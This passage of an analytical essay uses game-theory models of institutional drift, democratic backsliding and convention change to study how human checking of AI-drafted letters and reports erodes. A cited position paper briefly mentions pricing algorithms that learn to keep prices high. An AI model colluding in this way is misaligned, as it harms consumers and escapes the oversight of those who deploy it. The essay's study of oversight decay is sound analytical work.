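| 0 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 3.24 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.62 | 3.8% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 2.13 | 4.7% |
| 7 | 0.38 | 1.91 | 5.2% |

Reviewing stops only in the seventh year, but the last column rises from the beginning, which means that smaller and smaller changes could end the practice. An upgrade that reduced the error rate from 5% to 4% would not affect reviewing in the first four years but would end it in the fifth.

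The office could also repeat Genoa's experience with Barbarossa. Suppose inspectors arrive at the start, stay for ten years, and fine the office for mistakes, which doubles L to 200. By the end of the ten years, skill has fallen to 0.28, but a review is still worth 2.79 with the inspectors there, so the staff keep reviewing. Once the inspectors leave, a review is worth only 1.39, and the staff stop immediately. They had reviewed letters without inspectors ten years earlier because they were more skilled then, but an observer might easily conclude that they had become lazy.

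Unlike in the repeated game, foresight makes no difference here, because skill falls whether or not people foresee it. A rule that everyone writes some letters unaided would help if it gave people enough practice to stop the decline. The arrangement would then maintain the skill it depends on, somewhat as Venice's rules kept its clans from arming.

### Sudden breaks and gradual change

Greif and Laitin's account fits a sudden collapse better than a slow change in what people do. But users of coding agents appear to give up manual approval gradually, and the caseworker's checks grew shorter year by year. Genoa doesn't perfectly fit the model of sudden collapse either. Its clans were investing heavily in fortifications by 1143, two decades before they went to war, so some of their behaviour was visibly changing while they still kept the peace.

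When caseworkers differ, reviewing can decline gradually across the office even though each caseworker stops abruptly. Suppose the cost of a review varies evenly from 1 to 3 across a large staff, so the average is still 2. Everyone reviews for the first two years. The share of caseworkers who review then falls to 81% after four years, 46% after seven and 20% after ten, and nobody reviews after fourteen.

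That can't explain why a single caseworker spends a little less time each year. For that, the choice has to be one of degree. Suppose that in m minutes, up to ten, she catches an error with probability s × √(m/10), and that each minute costs 0.2, so a full ten-minute review still costs 2. The best number of minutes is then

m = 10 × (s/0.8)².

As her skill falls by a tenth a year, she spends 10 minutes per letter at first, then 8.1, then 6.6. She never suddenly stops. In this version every small change in skill affects what she does, so skill is an ordinary state variable and no longer a quasi-parameter in Greif and Laitin's sense.

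The long calm and sudden break therefore come from combining slow erosion with a choice that people treat as all or nothing, such as whether to go to war. Records of individual reviewers could show whether checking in an office follows this pattern or declines smoothly. If each person's checking time holds steady and then collapses, differences among staff probably explain why the office average falls gradually. If everyone's time shrinks together, the idea of a quasi-parameter isn't needed to explain the decline, although the office still needs to know what is happening to reviewers' skill.

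### Does the theory explain the change or only describe it?

In *Explaining Institutional Change*, the philosophers Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021) argue that rational-choice theories of institutions have a deeper problem than a missing variable. The theories suffer from "endogeneity blindness", an inability to capture change that arises from within. Aydinonat and Ylikoski blame the wish for very general theories. A theorist who wants to explain why money exists will leave out the history of any particular currency, and will tend to assume that people are alike, that no earlier institutions matter and that everyone reads the rules the same way. These simplifications leave out many of the internal causes of change.

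Aydinonat and Ylikoski call the quasi-parameter ingenious because it lets the same mechanisms explain both stability and change. But they also call it a placeholder, because researchers can't tell from the theory which conditions will turn out to be quasi-parameters and have to decide case by case. They think the historical details are what explain the Genoa and Venice story, and that a reader could discard the formal models without losing much.

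A related weakness is that the game doesn't determine how a quasi-parameter changes. The modeller chose to make b fall by 1 each round in the repeated game and skill fall by a tenth a year in the office. The theory doesn't predict the speed of change, so the podestà system, which lasted for 145 years, could also have been called self-undermining if it had lasted for 45 or 300. Greif and Laitin chose a game that repeats unchanged because they think fully dynamic games require more foresight and calculation than people have. They acknowledge that a more explicitly dynamic framework would help, and some models of democratic backsliding provide one by treating the strength of a norm as a state variable.

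Quasi-parameters need not be found only in hindsight. To show that an institution is self-enforcing, the analyst has to write down the conditions that make it so, and these give a short list of candidates. For the office, the list is s, e, L and c. Before anything has gone wrong, someone can ask whether approving AI drafts is likely to change each of them. Skill is an obvious candidate, and the error rate is another if developers train the system on careless approvals. The office can then measure both. Greif and Laitin tried something similar with Estonia, where politics in the 1990s divided Estonians from Russian-speakers. They projected that the high status of Estonian would lead young Russian-speakers to assimilate, which would slowly weaken that division. The projection could turn out to be wrong, so it isn't hindsight.

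Greif and Laitin admit that their models keep a "tautological residue" until someone tests them on facts not used to build them. They propose checking marriage records, since marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice than in Genoa if the models are right. The Genoese model also seems more necessary than Aydinonat and Ylikoski suggest. Few readers of a narrative about feuding clans would expect that peace itself held back trade, or that a threat from Germany would bring new privileges in North Africa. Part of the law of motion does come from the game, because arming was each clan's best response to the other. The evidence that clan loyalty and the norm of revenge grew is weaker, since Greif and Laitin largely infer this growth from the incentives supposed to have caused it.

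The reply is weaker against another source of change that Aydinonat and Ylikoski describe. Rules are usually ambiguous, and people learn them from a limited number of examples, so their interpretations can diverge without any change in payoffs or skill. The European Union's treaties, for instance, leave room for its institutions to bargain over how to apply them, and the resulting informal practices can shape the next treaty. An office rule that caseworkers must "review" every letter is just as ambiguous. A newcomer who has only watched colleagues skim may sincerely believe that the rule requires only skimming. She wouldn't appear in the inequality as someone who had stopped reviewing, and more skill or higher fines wouldn't necessarily change her understanding of the word.

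## Democratic backsliding: erosion as the result of equilibrium play

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of the limits on elected leaders, usually by the leaders themselves. A government might replace some judges one year and the officials who run elections a few years later, while people go on voting as before. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a recent wave of formal models. Unlike the players in Greif and Laitin's account, who don't notice conditions shifting, the players in many models of backsliding know that today's choices will change tomorrow's conditions and take this into account. If democracy still erodes in such a model, equilibrium analysis can describe drift without assuming that anyone overlooked it.

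### How a leader can gain by backing down

Surveys and experiments suggest that voters dislike attacks on democratic norms, yet leaders who make such attacks often gain support. In 2018, the Italian politician Matteo Salvini clashed with the country's president by insisting on a candidate for finance minister who had drawn up a plan for leaving the euro. The job eventually went to someone less controversial. Salvini's approval rating rose by nine points during the clash, although the president remained more popular. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato explain how voters' dislike of a fight like this can itself help the leader.

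In their model, a leader decides whether to challenge a norm. Voters see the challenge and form an expectation of how bad things will get. The leader then decides how far to go, and voters judge him partly by the outcome and partly by whether it was better or worse than they had feared. Let d be the damage to democracy, with d = 1 if he carries the attack all the way through. The damage that voters feel is

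D = d + w × (d − expected d),

where w is the weight they put on surprises. His support is then

½ − ψ × D/(1 + D),

where ψ is larger when fewer voters hold extreme views.

Suppose that w = 1, ψ = 0.45, and a challenge does damage of 0.4 even if the leader retreats. A leader who leaves the norm alone has 50% support. Voters don't know what kind of leader is behind a challenge, and they expect five challengers in six to carry it through, so the expected damage is 0.9. If the leader retreats, the damage is 0.5 less than voters expected, so the damage they feel is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and his support rises to 55%. If he carries the challenge through, it falls to 26%. This is an equilibrium if leaders' views are spread so that one challenger in six does prefer to retreat, because voters' expectations are then correct on average.

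The tactic depends on voters being unsure about the leader. If they knew he would stop at 0.4, they would expect 0.4 and feel no relief, and his support after the retreat would be only 37%. Grillo and Prato prove that these opportunistic challenges become more common as voters grow less certain of leaders' views. If voters are uncertain enough and put enough weight on surprises, even some leaders who dislike backsliding will do it to gain popularity. Grillo and Prato connect this to the decline of parties with clear programmes. Voters used to be able to infer roughly what a leader wanted from those programmes.

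Stronger courts have a mixed effect in this model. They limit the damage that remains after a retreat, so voters feel more relief and more leaders may find a challenge worth trying. But leaders carry fewer of those challenges through to the end.

The evidence comes from a handful of episodes. In August 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, obtained a five-week suspension of Parliament as a Brexit deadline approached. More of the British public opposed the suspension (46%) than supported it (30%). Johnson's net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson accepted the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval was +2%. But he also reached a new Brexit deal with the European Union that month, which could explain much of the recovery. In Poland,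 the ruling party let a near-total ban on abortion advance through parliament in 2016 and dropped it after mass protests. The party's support fell from about 40% to 35% and then recovered to 38%, so it made no net gain.

Grillo and Prato also consider two rival explanations. Voters might get used to violations, but then leaders would have little reason to retreat. Or leaders might be testing how much resistance they will meet. They would then retreat when opposition turned out to be strong, so a retreat should come with a sharp fall in popularity. The recoveries count against both explanations, though a few episodes that fit the pattern can't show how often retreats go badly for the leader.

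The model covers one challenge by one leader, so it explains a single step of erosion rather than a long decline. A leader who repeated the tactic would teach voters that he usually backs down, and they would feel less relief each time. A new leader could use the tactic on voters who don't know him, in a democracy that his predecessor had already damaged. To follow erosion over several leaders, a model has to include the damage each one leaves to the next.

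### Norms that leaders inherit

Fuchs and Fukuda (2024), in *Shaping Institutions*, do this by making the strength of a norm, N, a state variable. In each period a leader either respects the norm or abuses her position. Respect strengthens the norm for the next period and abuse weakens it:

next N = (1 − δ) × N + δ × N₀ + γ after respect,

next N = (1 − δ) × N + δ × N₀ − γ after abuse.

N₀ is the level of N that the formal rules, such as the text of a constitution, support. If leaders' behaviour had no effect, N would return to N₀ at a rate set by δ. γ determines how much one period of good or bad behaviour affects N.

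A leader's choice depends on the strength of the norm, N, and on her own honesty, h. Abuse changes her payoff in the current period by −(N + h), so it is more tempting when norms are weak and when she is less honest. Abuse also affects her chances of staying in office. When norms are strong, a scandal may end her career, but when they are weak, she may be able to stay in power through patronage or election interference.

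Suppose every leader serves a single term, so she considers only the current period and abuses her position whenever N + h is below zero. Let N₀ = 0, δ = 0.2 and γ = 1, and let honesty, h, be uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. The first leader is as likely to respect the norm as to abuse her position. If she respects it, N rises to 1 and her successor has a 75% chance of respecting it too. If the successor does, N rises to 1.8 and the chance for the third leader is 95%. After three leaders who respect the norm, N is 2.44, and even the least honest leader will respect it. After three abusive leaders, N would instead be −2.44, and even the most honest leader would abuse her position. With these numbers and the same constitution, a country ends up with strong norms about 84% of the time if its first leader respects the norm, and about 16% of the time if she doesn't.

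Fuchs and Fukuda's main result is that such a system has four possible long-run patterns. Leaders may end up always abusing their position, or always respecting the norm, whatever happened early on. They may alternate between the two forever, if there are always some leaders who would abuse their position even under strong norms and some who wouldn't even under weak ones. Or, as in the example, the system may settle at either extreme, depending on what the early leaders do. This last pattern can't occur if N is fixed, because one leader's behaviour then doesn't change the norm the next leader faces.

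Strong and weak norms are two attractors, in the terms used for the benefits office, and the norm drifts towards one of them along an equilibrium path.

Fuchs and Fukuda illustrate the two-outcome pattern with Argentina, which modelled its constitution on that of the United States. In 1863 the two countries scored similarly on indices of executive corruption and judicial limits on the executive, but they have since diverged widely. Fuchs and Fukuda acknowledge that many other things could explain the difference, and that data may not distinguish the two-outcome pattern from endless alternation, because an alternating system can spend a long time near one extreme before it switches. In terms of Page's distinction, early leaders may have determined where Argentina is now without determining where it will be in two centuries. The model doesn't predict how long either process takes.

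When leaders can stay in office for many periods, Fuchs and Fukuda find that a more patient leader may be more likely to abuse her position, because the rewards of abuse grow as the norm weakens and she expects to still be in office to enjoy them. The risk of losing office can outweigh this if the job is valuable enough. For the same reasons, a leader who is allowed another term may behave for longer to keep her job, or she may start undermining the norm earlier because she has more time to benefit.

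### Voters and courts who see it coming

Erosion can also continue when the people who could stop it understand what is happening. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) model a leader who can build up an advantage that makes him harder to remove, and voters who decide at each stage whether to keep supporting him. They find that backsliding can happen in two ways. Voters may like the leader so much more than his likely opponents that they knowingly accept the erosion, since the power to replace him is worth little to them. Or voters may prefer any opponent to him, so he can stay in office only by weakening democracy. Democracy is safe from backsliding when voters find opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

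Courts and legislatures can give way for a different reason. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Howell and co-authors in which a court may want the president to have wide powers in some future emergency. If it blocks an expansion of his authority, it may lack a remedy when the emergency comes, so it allows a modest one. The expanded authority becomes the starting point for his next request, which can go a little further. The engineers at NASA raised their limit for acceptable damage in much the same way, but the court in this model acts knowingly.

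### When patience prevents the first step

So far, foresight has done little to stop erosion. But it can be decisive when the people taking a step will suffer from the next one. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020) argue in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* that most institutions change constantly, along paths shaped by past choices. But their work also explains why people may refuse a change they would like. The change could hand the next decision to others who would go further, and a patient group will accept the present arrangement to avoid that slippery slope.

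Suppose a parliamentary majority gets 2 a year while parliament keeps its powers. If it lets the president choose the judges, it gets 3 for one year, because the courts stop blocking its laws. But the president and his judges then control the next decision, and they take away parliament's powers, which leaves the majority with 0 for ever. Let β be the majority's discount factor, the value it puts today on a payoff of 1 next year. Staying is worth

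2 + 2β + 2β² + … = 2/(1 − β),

and moving is worth 3. The majority stays when 2/(1 − β) is greater than 3, which means when β is above 1/3.

That is a low threshold for yearly decisions. At β = 0.9, staying is worth 20. But if the president will wait ten years before taking the second step, and the majority gets 3 a year until then, staying is better only if β¹⁰ is above 1/3, which requires a β of about 0.9 or more. A long delay between a step and its consequences therefore makes the step much more tempting.

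A patient majority might also move because it is unsure what the president will do. If he leaves parliament alone, the majority gets 3 a year for ever. At β = 0.9, it moves if it thinks the chance of a second step is below about 37%. It also moves, however patient it is, if the later losses fall on someone else, such as voters or a future parliament, and its own payoff only returns to 2.

In a game with full foresight, a group starts a slide it would regret only if it is impatient, is uncertain about what others will do, or can leave the damage to someone else. Grillo and Prato's leader exploits uncertainty, while Fuchs and Fukuda's leaders leave much of the damage to citizens and successors. Luo and Przeworski's contented voters don't regret the slide because they think the leader is worth it.

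### Small steps

The parliamentary majority had to choose between staying put and taking a large step. Gieczewski (2020) shows in *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations* that patience has a different effect when steps can be as small as people like. He studies organisations that people can freely join and leave, such as cities and trade unions. Members vote on a policy, which attracts some people and drives others away, and the new membership votes on the next policy.

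Suppose a city has a tax rate of 20%, and a slide would end at 10%. At every rate in between, the median resident wants to cut the rate by 30% of its distance from 10%. At 20% she wants 17%, but a rate of 17% would attract new residents and the new median resident would want 14.9%, and so on. Suppose also that a resident's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the tax rate and her ideal. If the median resident at 20% had to choose between 20% for ever and 10% for ever, she would choose 20%, because it is three points from her ideal and 10% is seven points away.

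The slide still happens if the city votes often and can choose any rate. Under Gieczewski's formula, the gap in this example shrinks at three quarters of the residents' discount rate, so greater patience slows the slide without stopping it. If residents discount the future at 4% a year, the gap shrinks by 3% a year and halves in about 23 years, compared with about 46 years if they discount it at 2%.

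The median resident accepts a tiny cut because it brings the rate closer to her ideal and passes control to someone who wants almost the same things. The rate moves towards her ideal of 17% for the first twelve years. It takes about thirty years to get further from her ideal than 20% was, and she heavily discounts losses that far in the future. Over the whole path, she is no worse off than if the rate had stayed at 20%.

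Gieczewski contrasts this with the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, who assume a fixed list of possible arrangements. Each step then has a minimum size, and people who are patient enough may refuse to take it. So whether foresight can stop a slide depends partly on whether the rules allow small changes. In Gieczewski's example, a country that can lower an income requirement for voting a little at a time may slide all the way to full democracy, while one that can extend the vote only to a few broad groups, such as taxpayers or people who can read, may stop early.

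The same could be true of the delegation level in the benefits office, if each increase changes who works there. Caseworkers who care about checking might leave as the AI system takes over more letters, and their replacements might be happy to hand over a few more. Delegation might keep growing if the office can change the share of letters it reviews by a percentage point a year, but stop if the only options are to review all of them, half or none. But if the same far-sighted manager kept control throughout, she could stop at the level she preferred.

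### Who takes the eroding step?

Grillo and colleagues avoid the term "democratic erosion" because it suggests a spontaneous process, whereas in every theory they review, actors pursue goals and choose what happens. For example, a president asks for more power, or a leader decides to abuse her position. Even in Gieczewski's city, where no single resident affects the outcome, a majority votes for each cut.

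Some delegation to AI involves actors like these. A minister may automate a benefits system to cut its budget, and a software company may change a default setting for all its customers. A manager could even use Grillo and Prato's tactic by announcing that AI will decide every claim and then having it decide only half, which would leave the staff relieved.

This explanation is harder to apply to the caseworker who spends a little less time on each letter. She chooses to save a few minutes, but she doesn't gain from a weaker norm of checking, and her effect on it is too small to notice. Researchers in organisation studies have proposed a theory of institutional drift for cases like hers. It holds that even very small variations in how people do their jobs and deal with one another can add up to significant institutional change (Schulich School of Business, *How Organizations Slowly Change Over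 Time*, 2021).

Fuchs and Fukuda's law of motion can describe this if a large staff replaces the single leader. Let N be the strength of the norm of careful checking, and let each caseworker check carefully if N + h is above zero. Keep the earlier numbers, but let N change each year by the share of staff who check carefully minus the share who skim. As long as N is between −2 and 2, the share who check is (2 + N)/4, and the law becomes

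next N = 0.8N + 0.5N = 1.3N.

An office that starts exactly at zero stays there. If it starts at −0.1, 47.5% of its staff check carefully at first. That share falls to 41% after five years and 16% after ten, and after twelve years nobody checks. If the office starts at +0.1, the share rises instead, and after twelve years everyone checks.

A model of many small players can therefore produce drift even when no one's decision makes a visible difference. The behaviour is still a strategic equilibrium, because each caseworker does what suits her at the current N. Seeing the whole path in advance wouldn't change her choice, even if she would much rather work in a careful office, because her own checking wouldn't change N. Nearly all the harm from her skimming falls on colleagues, successors and the people whose claims she handles. The equilibrium determines who checks at each level of N, while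 the assumed law of motion determines whether the norm slides and how fast. If N returned towards zero by 60% a year instead of 20%, the law would be next N = 0.9N, and small departures from zero would fade.

The remedies differ too. Voters can remove a leader who abuses power, and a court can block him, but an office with no such person needs something that shifts everyone's behaviour at once, such as a minimum number of full checks per week. At the start, raising N by slightly more than 0.1 would reverse the slide, but after ten years the increase would have to be about 1.4. Fuchs and Fukuda advise young organisations to take special care in choosing their leaders. By the same reasoning, an office should watch its checking habits most closely in the first months after it adopts an AI system.

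Records could help us tell which kind of model fits. If managers or suppliers drive the change, checking should drop when a new manager arrives or a default setting changes. If the staff's shared habits drive it, checking should decline across many people at once and keep declining as managers come and go. The history of Claude Code has some of both, since many users had stopped approving every command by hand before Anthropic changed the default.

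## Shared conventions: how small errors select one equilibrium over another

In the model of an office with a norm of careful checking, either everybody ends up checking or nobody does. Either outcome then lasts forever, because nothing in the model can change it. Real populations do sometimes abandon a settled convention, and in the early 1990s several game theorists proposed that this happens because people make mistakes. A few mistakes at the same time can push a population out of one equilibrium and into another. The population will spend less time in an equilibrium that takes fewer mistakes to leave.

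### Counting the errors

Suppose 20 organisations send one another case files drafted by AI systems. In each period, every organisation deals with a randomly chosen partner and either checks its files or doesn't. An organisation that checks gets a benefit of 4 if its partner also checks, but 0 if its partner doesn't, because the combined file is then unreliable and the effort is wasted. An organisation that doesn't check gets 3 whatever its partner does. Checking is therefore the better choice only if more than three quarters of organisations check, since its expected benefit is 4 times the share that do.

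"Everyone checks" and "nobody checks" are both Nash equilibria, and every organisation prefers the first. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies how a population moves between equilibria like these. In the version of the model presented in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), players choose the best reply to what the population is doing now, without trying to forecast what others will do. With a small probability, they do something else. This error might be a lapse, an experiment, or the action of a newcomer who doesn't know the custom.

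Suppose each organisation errs 5% of the time and none switches when the two options are exactly tied. If everyone is checking, five simultaneous errors leave 15 organisations checking, which is a tie, so it takes six to make not checking the best reply. The chance of six or more errors in one period is about 0.0003, so the checking convention lasts about 3,000 periods on average. To return to checking, at least 16 organisations must start checking by mistake in the same period, which takes more than 10¹⁷ periods on average. Over the long run, the organisations therefore spend almost all their time not checking, although that convention is worse for every one of them.

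"Nobody checks" is the stochastically stable state here, the one the population is in almost all the time when errors are rare. Rarer errors strengthen this result. At an error rate of 1%, the checking convention lasts about 29 million periods, while "nobody checks" lasts about 2 × 10²⁸. Peyton Young published a similar theory in the same year, in which players see only part of what others had done before. He also found that one convention typically prevails almost all the time when mistakes are very rare.

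In games with two options, small errors select the convention economists call risk-dominant, which is the better choice for someone who thinks a partner is equally likely to do either thing. Against such a partner, the average payoff is 2 for checking and 3 for not checking. Not checking is therefore selected despite the high payoff from mutual checking, because an organisation that checks has more to lose if its partner doesn't.

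### A long wait and a sudden flip

This model describes drift poorly. For about 3,000 periods, an observer would see roughly one organisation in 20 failing to check, with no trend. Then six or more would happen to fail in the same period, and in the next period nearly all the others would stop checking too. Genoa's peace also ended abruptly, but the city's wealth had been undermining it for years. In the model, nothing builds up. The chance of collapse in the next period is the same after 2,000 periods as at the start, so measuring skill or trust would give no warning.

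The waits are also implausibly long. If a period is a month, 3,000 periods is 250 years. With 40 organisations instead of 20, ending checking takes 11 simultaneous errors, and the average wait rises to about 340,000 periods. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when anyone in a large population may meet anyone else, history largely determines what people do over any finite horizon. In Page's terms, the starting point has no effect on the long-run distribution of outcomes, but it can affect what happens for longer than any institution has existed.

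The theory fits drift better if the payoffs change. Suppose the AI systems' drafts improve, so that not checking gradually pays more.

| Payoff from not checking | Share that must check for checking to pay | Simultaneous errors that end checking | Average wait in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | more than 75% | 6 | 3,000 |
| 3.2 | more than 80% | 5 | 390 |
| 3.4 | more than 85% | 4 | 63 |
| 3.6 | more than 90% | 3 | 13 |

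"Everyone checks" is an equilibrium in every row, but it withstands fewer and fewer errors down the table. If the organisations' own reliance on AI raises the payoff, checking is self-undermining in Greif and Laitin's sense, and the number of errors it can withstand measures how far the process has gone.

Even so, the visible change is sudden. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, argues that norms usually shift because individuals' expectations change by chance, outside conditions change, or people experiment deliberately. In each case, he expects change to be slow and fitful until it crosses a threshold, then to accelerate. He also expects norms to change in large jumps, because a small improvement takes far longer to spread than a big one and may be overtaken before it succeeds.

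### Organisations that deal only with their neighbours

The waits are much shorter if each organisation deals with only a few others. Suppose the 20 organisations are in a circle and each deals only with its two neighbours. An organisation with one neighbour that checks and one that doesn't gets 2 on average from checking and 3 from not checking, so it stops checking. If two adjacent organisations lapse together, each has a neighbour that doesn't check, so neither resumes checking, and the organisations on either side of them stop in the next period. The number that don't check grows by two each period and reaches all 20 after nine periods.

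At a 5% error rate, some pair of neighbouring organisations will stop checking by mistake in the same period about once in 21 periods, compared with once in 3,000 for the six errors needed before. For checking to return, all 20 organisations would have to start again in the same period, because an organisation with one neighbour that doesn't check is better off stopping. Weidenholzer points out that on a circle the speed of the change no longer depends on the size of the population, because the risk-dominant convention can start in a small cluster and spread.

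This version looks much more like drift because total checking declines gradually, by ten percentage points per period, even though each organisation stops abruptly. The same pattern appeared in the office whose caseworkers had different review costs. Records of who deals with whom could help distinguish the two explanations. If checking spreads or collapses through contact, organisations should stop checking soon after their partners do.

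Real networks lie between these extremes. In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, Montanari and Saberi found that a better strategy spreads slowly through well-connected networks and quickly through poorly connected ones where contacts are mostly local. Young found that change is fast when people belong to close-knit groups whose members deal mainly with one another. A new practice can become established inside such a group before outsiders pressure its members to stop.

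The bad outcome is less certain if organisations can choose their partners. In some of the models that Weidenholzer surveys, players can move to a place where others follow the efficient convention, the one with the higher payoff for everyone, and it can then become the norm. If some players can't move, the two conventions may coexist. This suggests letting the careful organisations among the 20 identify one another and exchange files only among themselves. How organisations learn also matters. In another of these models, players copy whoever has been most successful instead of working out a best reply, and the population settles on the efficient convention.

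### When deviations are deliberate

So far, we have assumed that errors are equally likely in both directions. Weidenholzer notes that different assumptions about errors can lead to a different long-run convention. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, object that people who defy a convention often do so on purpose. For example, an employer may lock out workers whose demands seem too high, but is unlikely to offer them a more generous contract by accident. In their model, people deviate only towards arrangements that would benefit them if enough others went along.

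Some experimental evidence supports this. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) cites a study by Lim and Neary in which about 2% of subjects departed from the best reply when it was also their preferred option, compared with about 21% when it wasn't.

Deliberate deviations would protect checking among the 20 organisations. They all do better when everyone checks, so none would try to end the convention, and some might try to restart it. Deliberate deviations could gradually end checking only if some group gained from its disappearance.

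Suppose five suppliers sell AI-drafted reports to 50 customers. Under one convention, suppliers review each report before delivery, and the supplier and the customer get 2 each. Under the other, suppliers deliver reports unreviewed, and the supplier gets 3 and the customer 0.8. If the two insist on different terms, they make no deal and get nothing. Customers do better to accept unreviewed reports once more than 71% of suppliers insist on them, which takes four of the five. Suppliers do better to return to review once more than 60% of customers insist on it, which takes 31 of the 50.

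Four suppliers are far more likely to deviate together by chance than 31 customers are. Unreviewed reports are therefore the stochastically stable convention, even though they reduce the combined payoff from 4 to 3.8. If errors were purely random, the result would be reversed, because two suppliers offering reviewed reports by mistake would be enough to restore the old convention. Hwang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how conventions that favour a small elite can last for a long time without laws to support them.

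Competition might give suppliers a motive to cut review if doing so lets them deliver faster or more cheaply. But it may also end review even if suppliers don't deviate at the same time. If skipping review is more profitable even while everyone else reviews, "everyone reviews" is no longer an equilibrium, and an inequality like the one for the benefits office explains why review stops.

### Conventions that survive a reform

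A regulator who wants to restore checking among the 20 organisations might pay each one 2 for doing it. Checking would then yield 6 if the partner checks and 2 if not, while not checking would still yield 3. An organisation that started checking alone would be worse off, so "nobody checks" would still be an equilibrium.

*Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) assumes status-quo inertia in such cases, meaning that people stay in the old equilibrium if it is still an equilibrium after a policy change. Taxes and subsidies often fail for this reason, and adding a better option may also fail while the old one is still available. Removing the old option can work, and replacing it with a specific new one can work better because it shows people where to coordinate.

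With the payment of 2, stochastic stability predicts a different long-run outcome. The organisations would eventually switch to checking and then check almost all the time. Checking is now worthwhile if more than a quarter of organisations do it, so it takes six simultaneous errors to start the practice and 16 to end it. But the average wait for a switch is again about 3,000 periods. Over ten years of monthly periods, the chance of a switch is about 4%, so a regulator would find it hard to tell whether the organisations would switch eventually or never. A payment slightly above 3 would work at once, because checking would then be worthwhile even for an organisation that did it alone. The payment could stop once everyone was checking.

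Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues assume inertia instead of deriving it, and they offer their cases from climate policy, finance and technology as illustrations, not tests. Their results on removing and replacing options also assume that the new game has only one equilibrium and that it is efficient. An option is harder to remove when nobody can see which option people chose. For example, a rule against approving files unread doesn't stop a reviewer from opening a file, waiting a minute and approving it without reading it.

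### The partial-adoption trap in health care

Doctors' use of AI may be a real case of a population stuck in the worse of two equilibria. Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, observes that doctors readily adopt AI tools for single tasks, while tools meant to change how a whole clinic works are widely installed but rarely change it. His main example is software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. A doctor can save time with it immediately, but the clinic can see more patients only if enough doctors reorganise their appointments that the booking system and support staff change too.

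In Ercole's model, each doctor rejects the tool, uses it partially, or reorganises her work around it. Doctors tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. The clinic-wide benefit appears only when effective adoption passes a threshold, and a partial user counts less towards it than a doctor who has reorganised.

Suppose partial use gives a doctor a benefit of 3 and a burden of 1, for a net benefit of 2. Reorganising has a direct benefit of 2 and a burden of 4, a net loss of 2, but once the clinic as a whole has changed, each doctor who reorganises gains another 6, for a net benefit of 4. If a partial user counts as 0.2 of a full adopter and the threshold for effective adoption is 0.6, the clinic reaches it when half the doctors reorganise and the rest are partial users (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). Below the threshold, doctors go back to partial use, and above it they move towards full adoption.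 A clinic where everyone starts by rejecting the tool can therefore change gradually, as one doctor after another finds partial use worthwhile, and then stop at partial use.

Doctors may also expect the hospital to keep the gains. If they think they will get 3 instead of 6, reorganising gives them only 1 even when everyone does it, and partial use is the only stable outcome. Norms among colleagues can also sustain partial use. Ercole concludes that rewarding individual doctors won't be enough, and that hospitals should first make credible promises to share the gains and then help whole teams change together.

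In his model, unlike in the 20-organisation example, the cost of reorganising is a state variable. While effective adoption is above the threshold, this cost falls as the old routines disappear, and it doesn't rise again if adoption falls back. So even if the clinic returns to exactly its earlier pattern of use, a failed attempt that got past the threshold makes the next one easier, unless it also damaged trust.

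Ercole doesn't test the model on data. Partial use might also persist because the benefits for the whole clinic are smaller than developers claim. A hospital could test between these explanations by reorganising a few whole clinics and then withdrawing the extra support. If Ercole is right, some of these clinics should keep working the new way once they pass the threshold.

### Fast deployment

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that deploying powerful AI can itself push a society into a bad equilibrium. A new system changes which strategies are available and which are rewarded, and small details of timing, scale and design may determine which equilibrium results. Companies can update AI systems in days, while organisations and laws take months or years to respond. By the time the harm is clear, lock-in may make the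 change very hard to reverse. This position paper draws on threshold models and on examples such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, but it does not estimate how often deployment moves a system from one equilibrium to another.

The error model suggests one way speed and scale could matter. The long waits before a convention changes depend on organisations making mistakes independently, but organisations that use the same AI system may all make mistakes at once. Suppose six of the 20 organisations buy from one supplier, and in each period there is a 5% chance of an update that makes all its customers skip their checks for that period. Such updates alone would end the checking convention after about 20 periods on average, instead of 3,000.

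If the supplier sent the same update to one customer per period, the convention would usually survive all six lapses. Each customer would lapse, see that nearly everyone else was still checking, and resume checking in the next period. A regulator worried about this risk could therefore ask suppliers to stagger their updates and confirm that early customers are still checking before updating the rest.

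## Competing technologies: lock-in and the case for out-of-equilibrium models

An organisation that skips its checks by mistake can resume them in the next period, but it can't reverse its choice of an AI system as easily, because staff get used to the system and the supplier improves it with use. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled choices of this kind, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Economists now often use the paper, which the *Economic Journal* published in 1989, to illustrate lock-in. Arthur later made a much broader case against equilibrium analysis.

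### How a lead of three decides a market

Suppose benefits offices are replacing their old software with one of two AI systems. System A sends letters out without review, and System B makes a caseworker approve each one. Half the offices care most about speed. To them, A is worth 10 plus the number of offices already using it, and B is worth 8 plus the number already using B. The other half care most about review, so their starting values are 8 for A and 10 for B. Earlier users add value because the supplier fixes the faults they report. An office buys when its old software fails, so it can't wait. It keeps the version it buys, so later users don't affect it. If both systems are worth the same to an office, it picks the one with the higher starting value.

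At first, every office buys its favourite. But suppose A gets three users ahead, say five to two. An office that prefers review now gets 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 2 = 12 from B, so it buys A as well. A is then four ahead, and every later office has more reason to buy it. The same happens for B if it gets three ahead.

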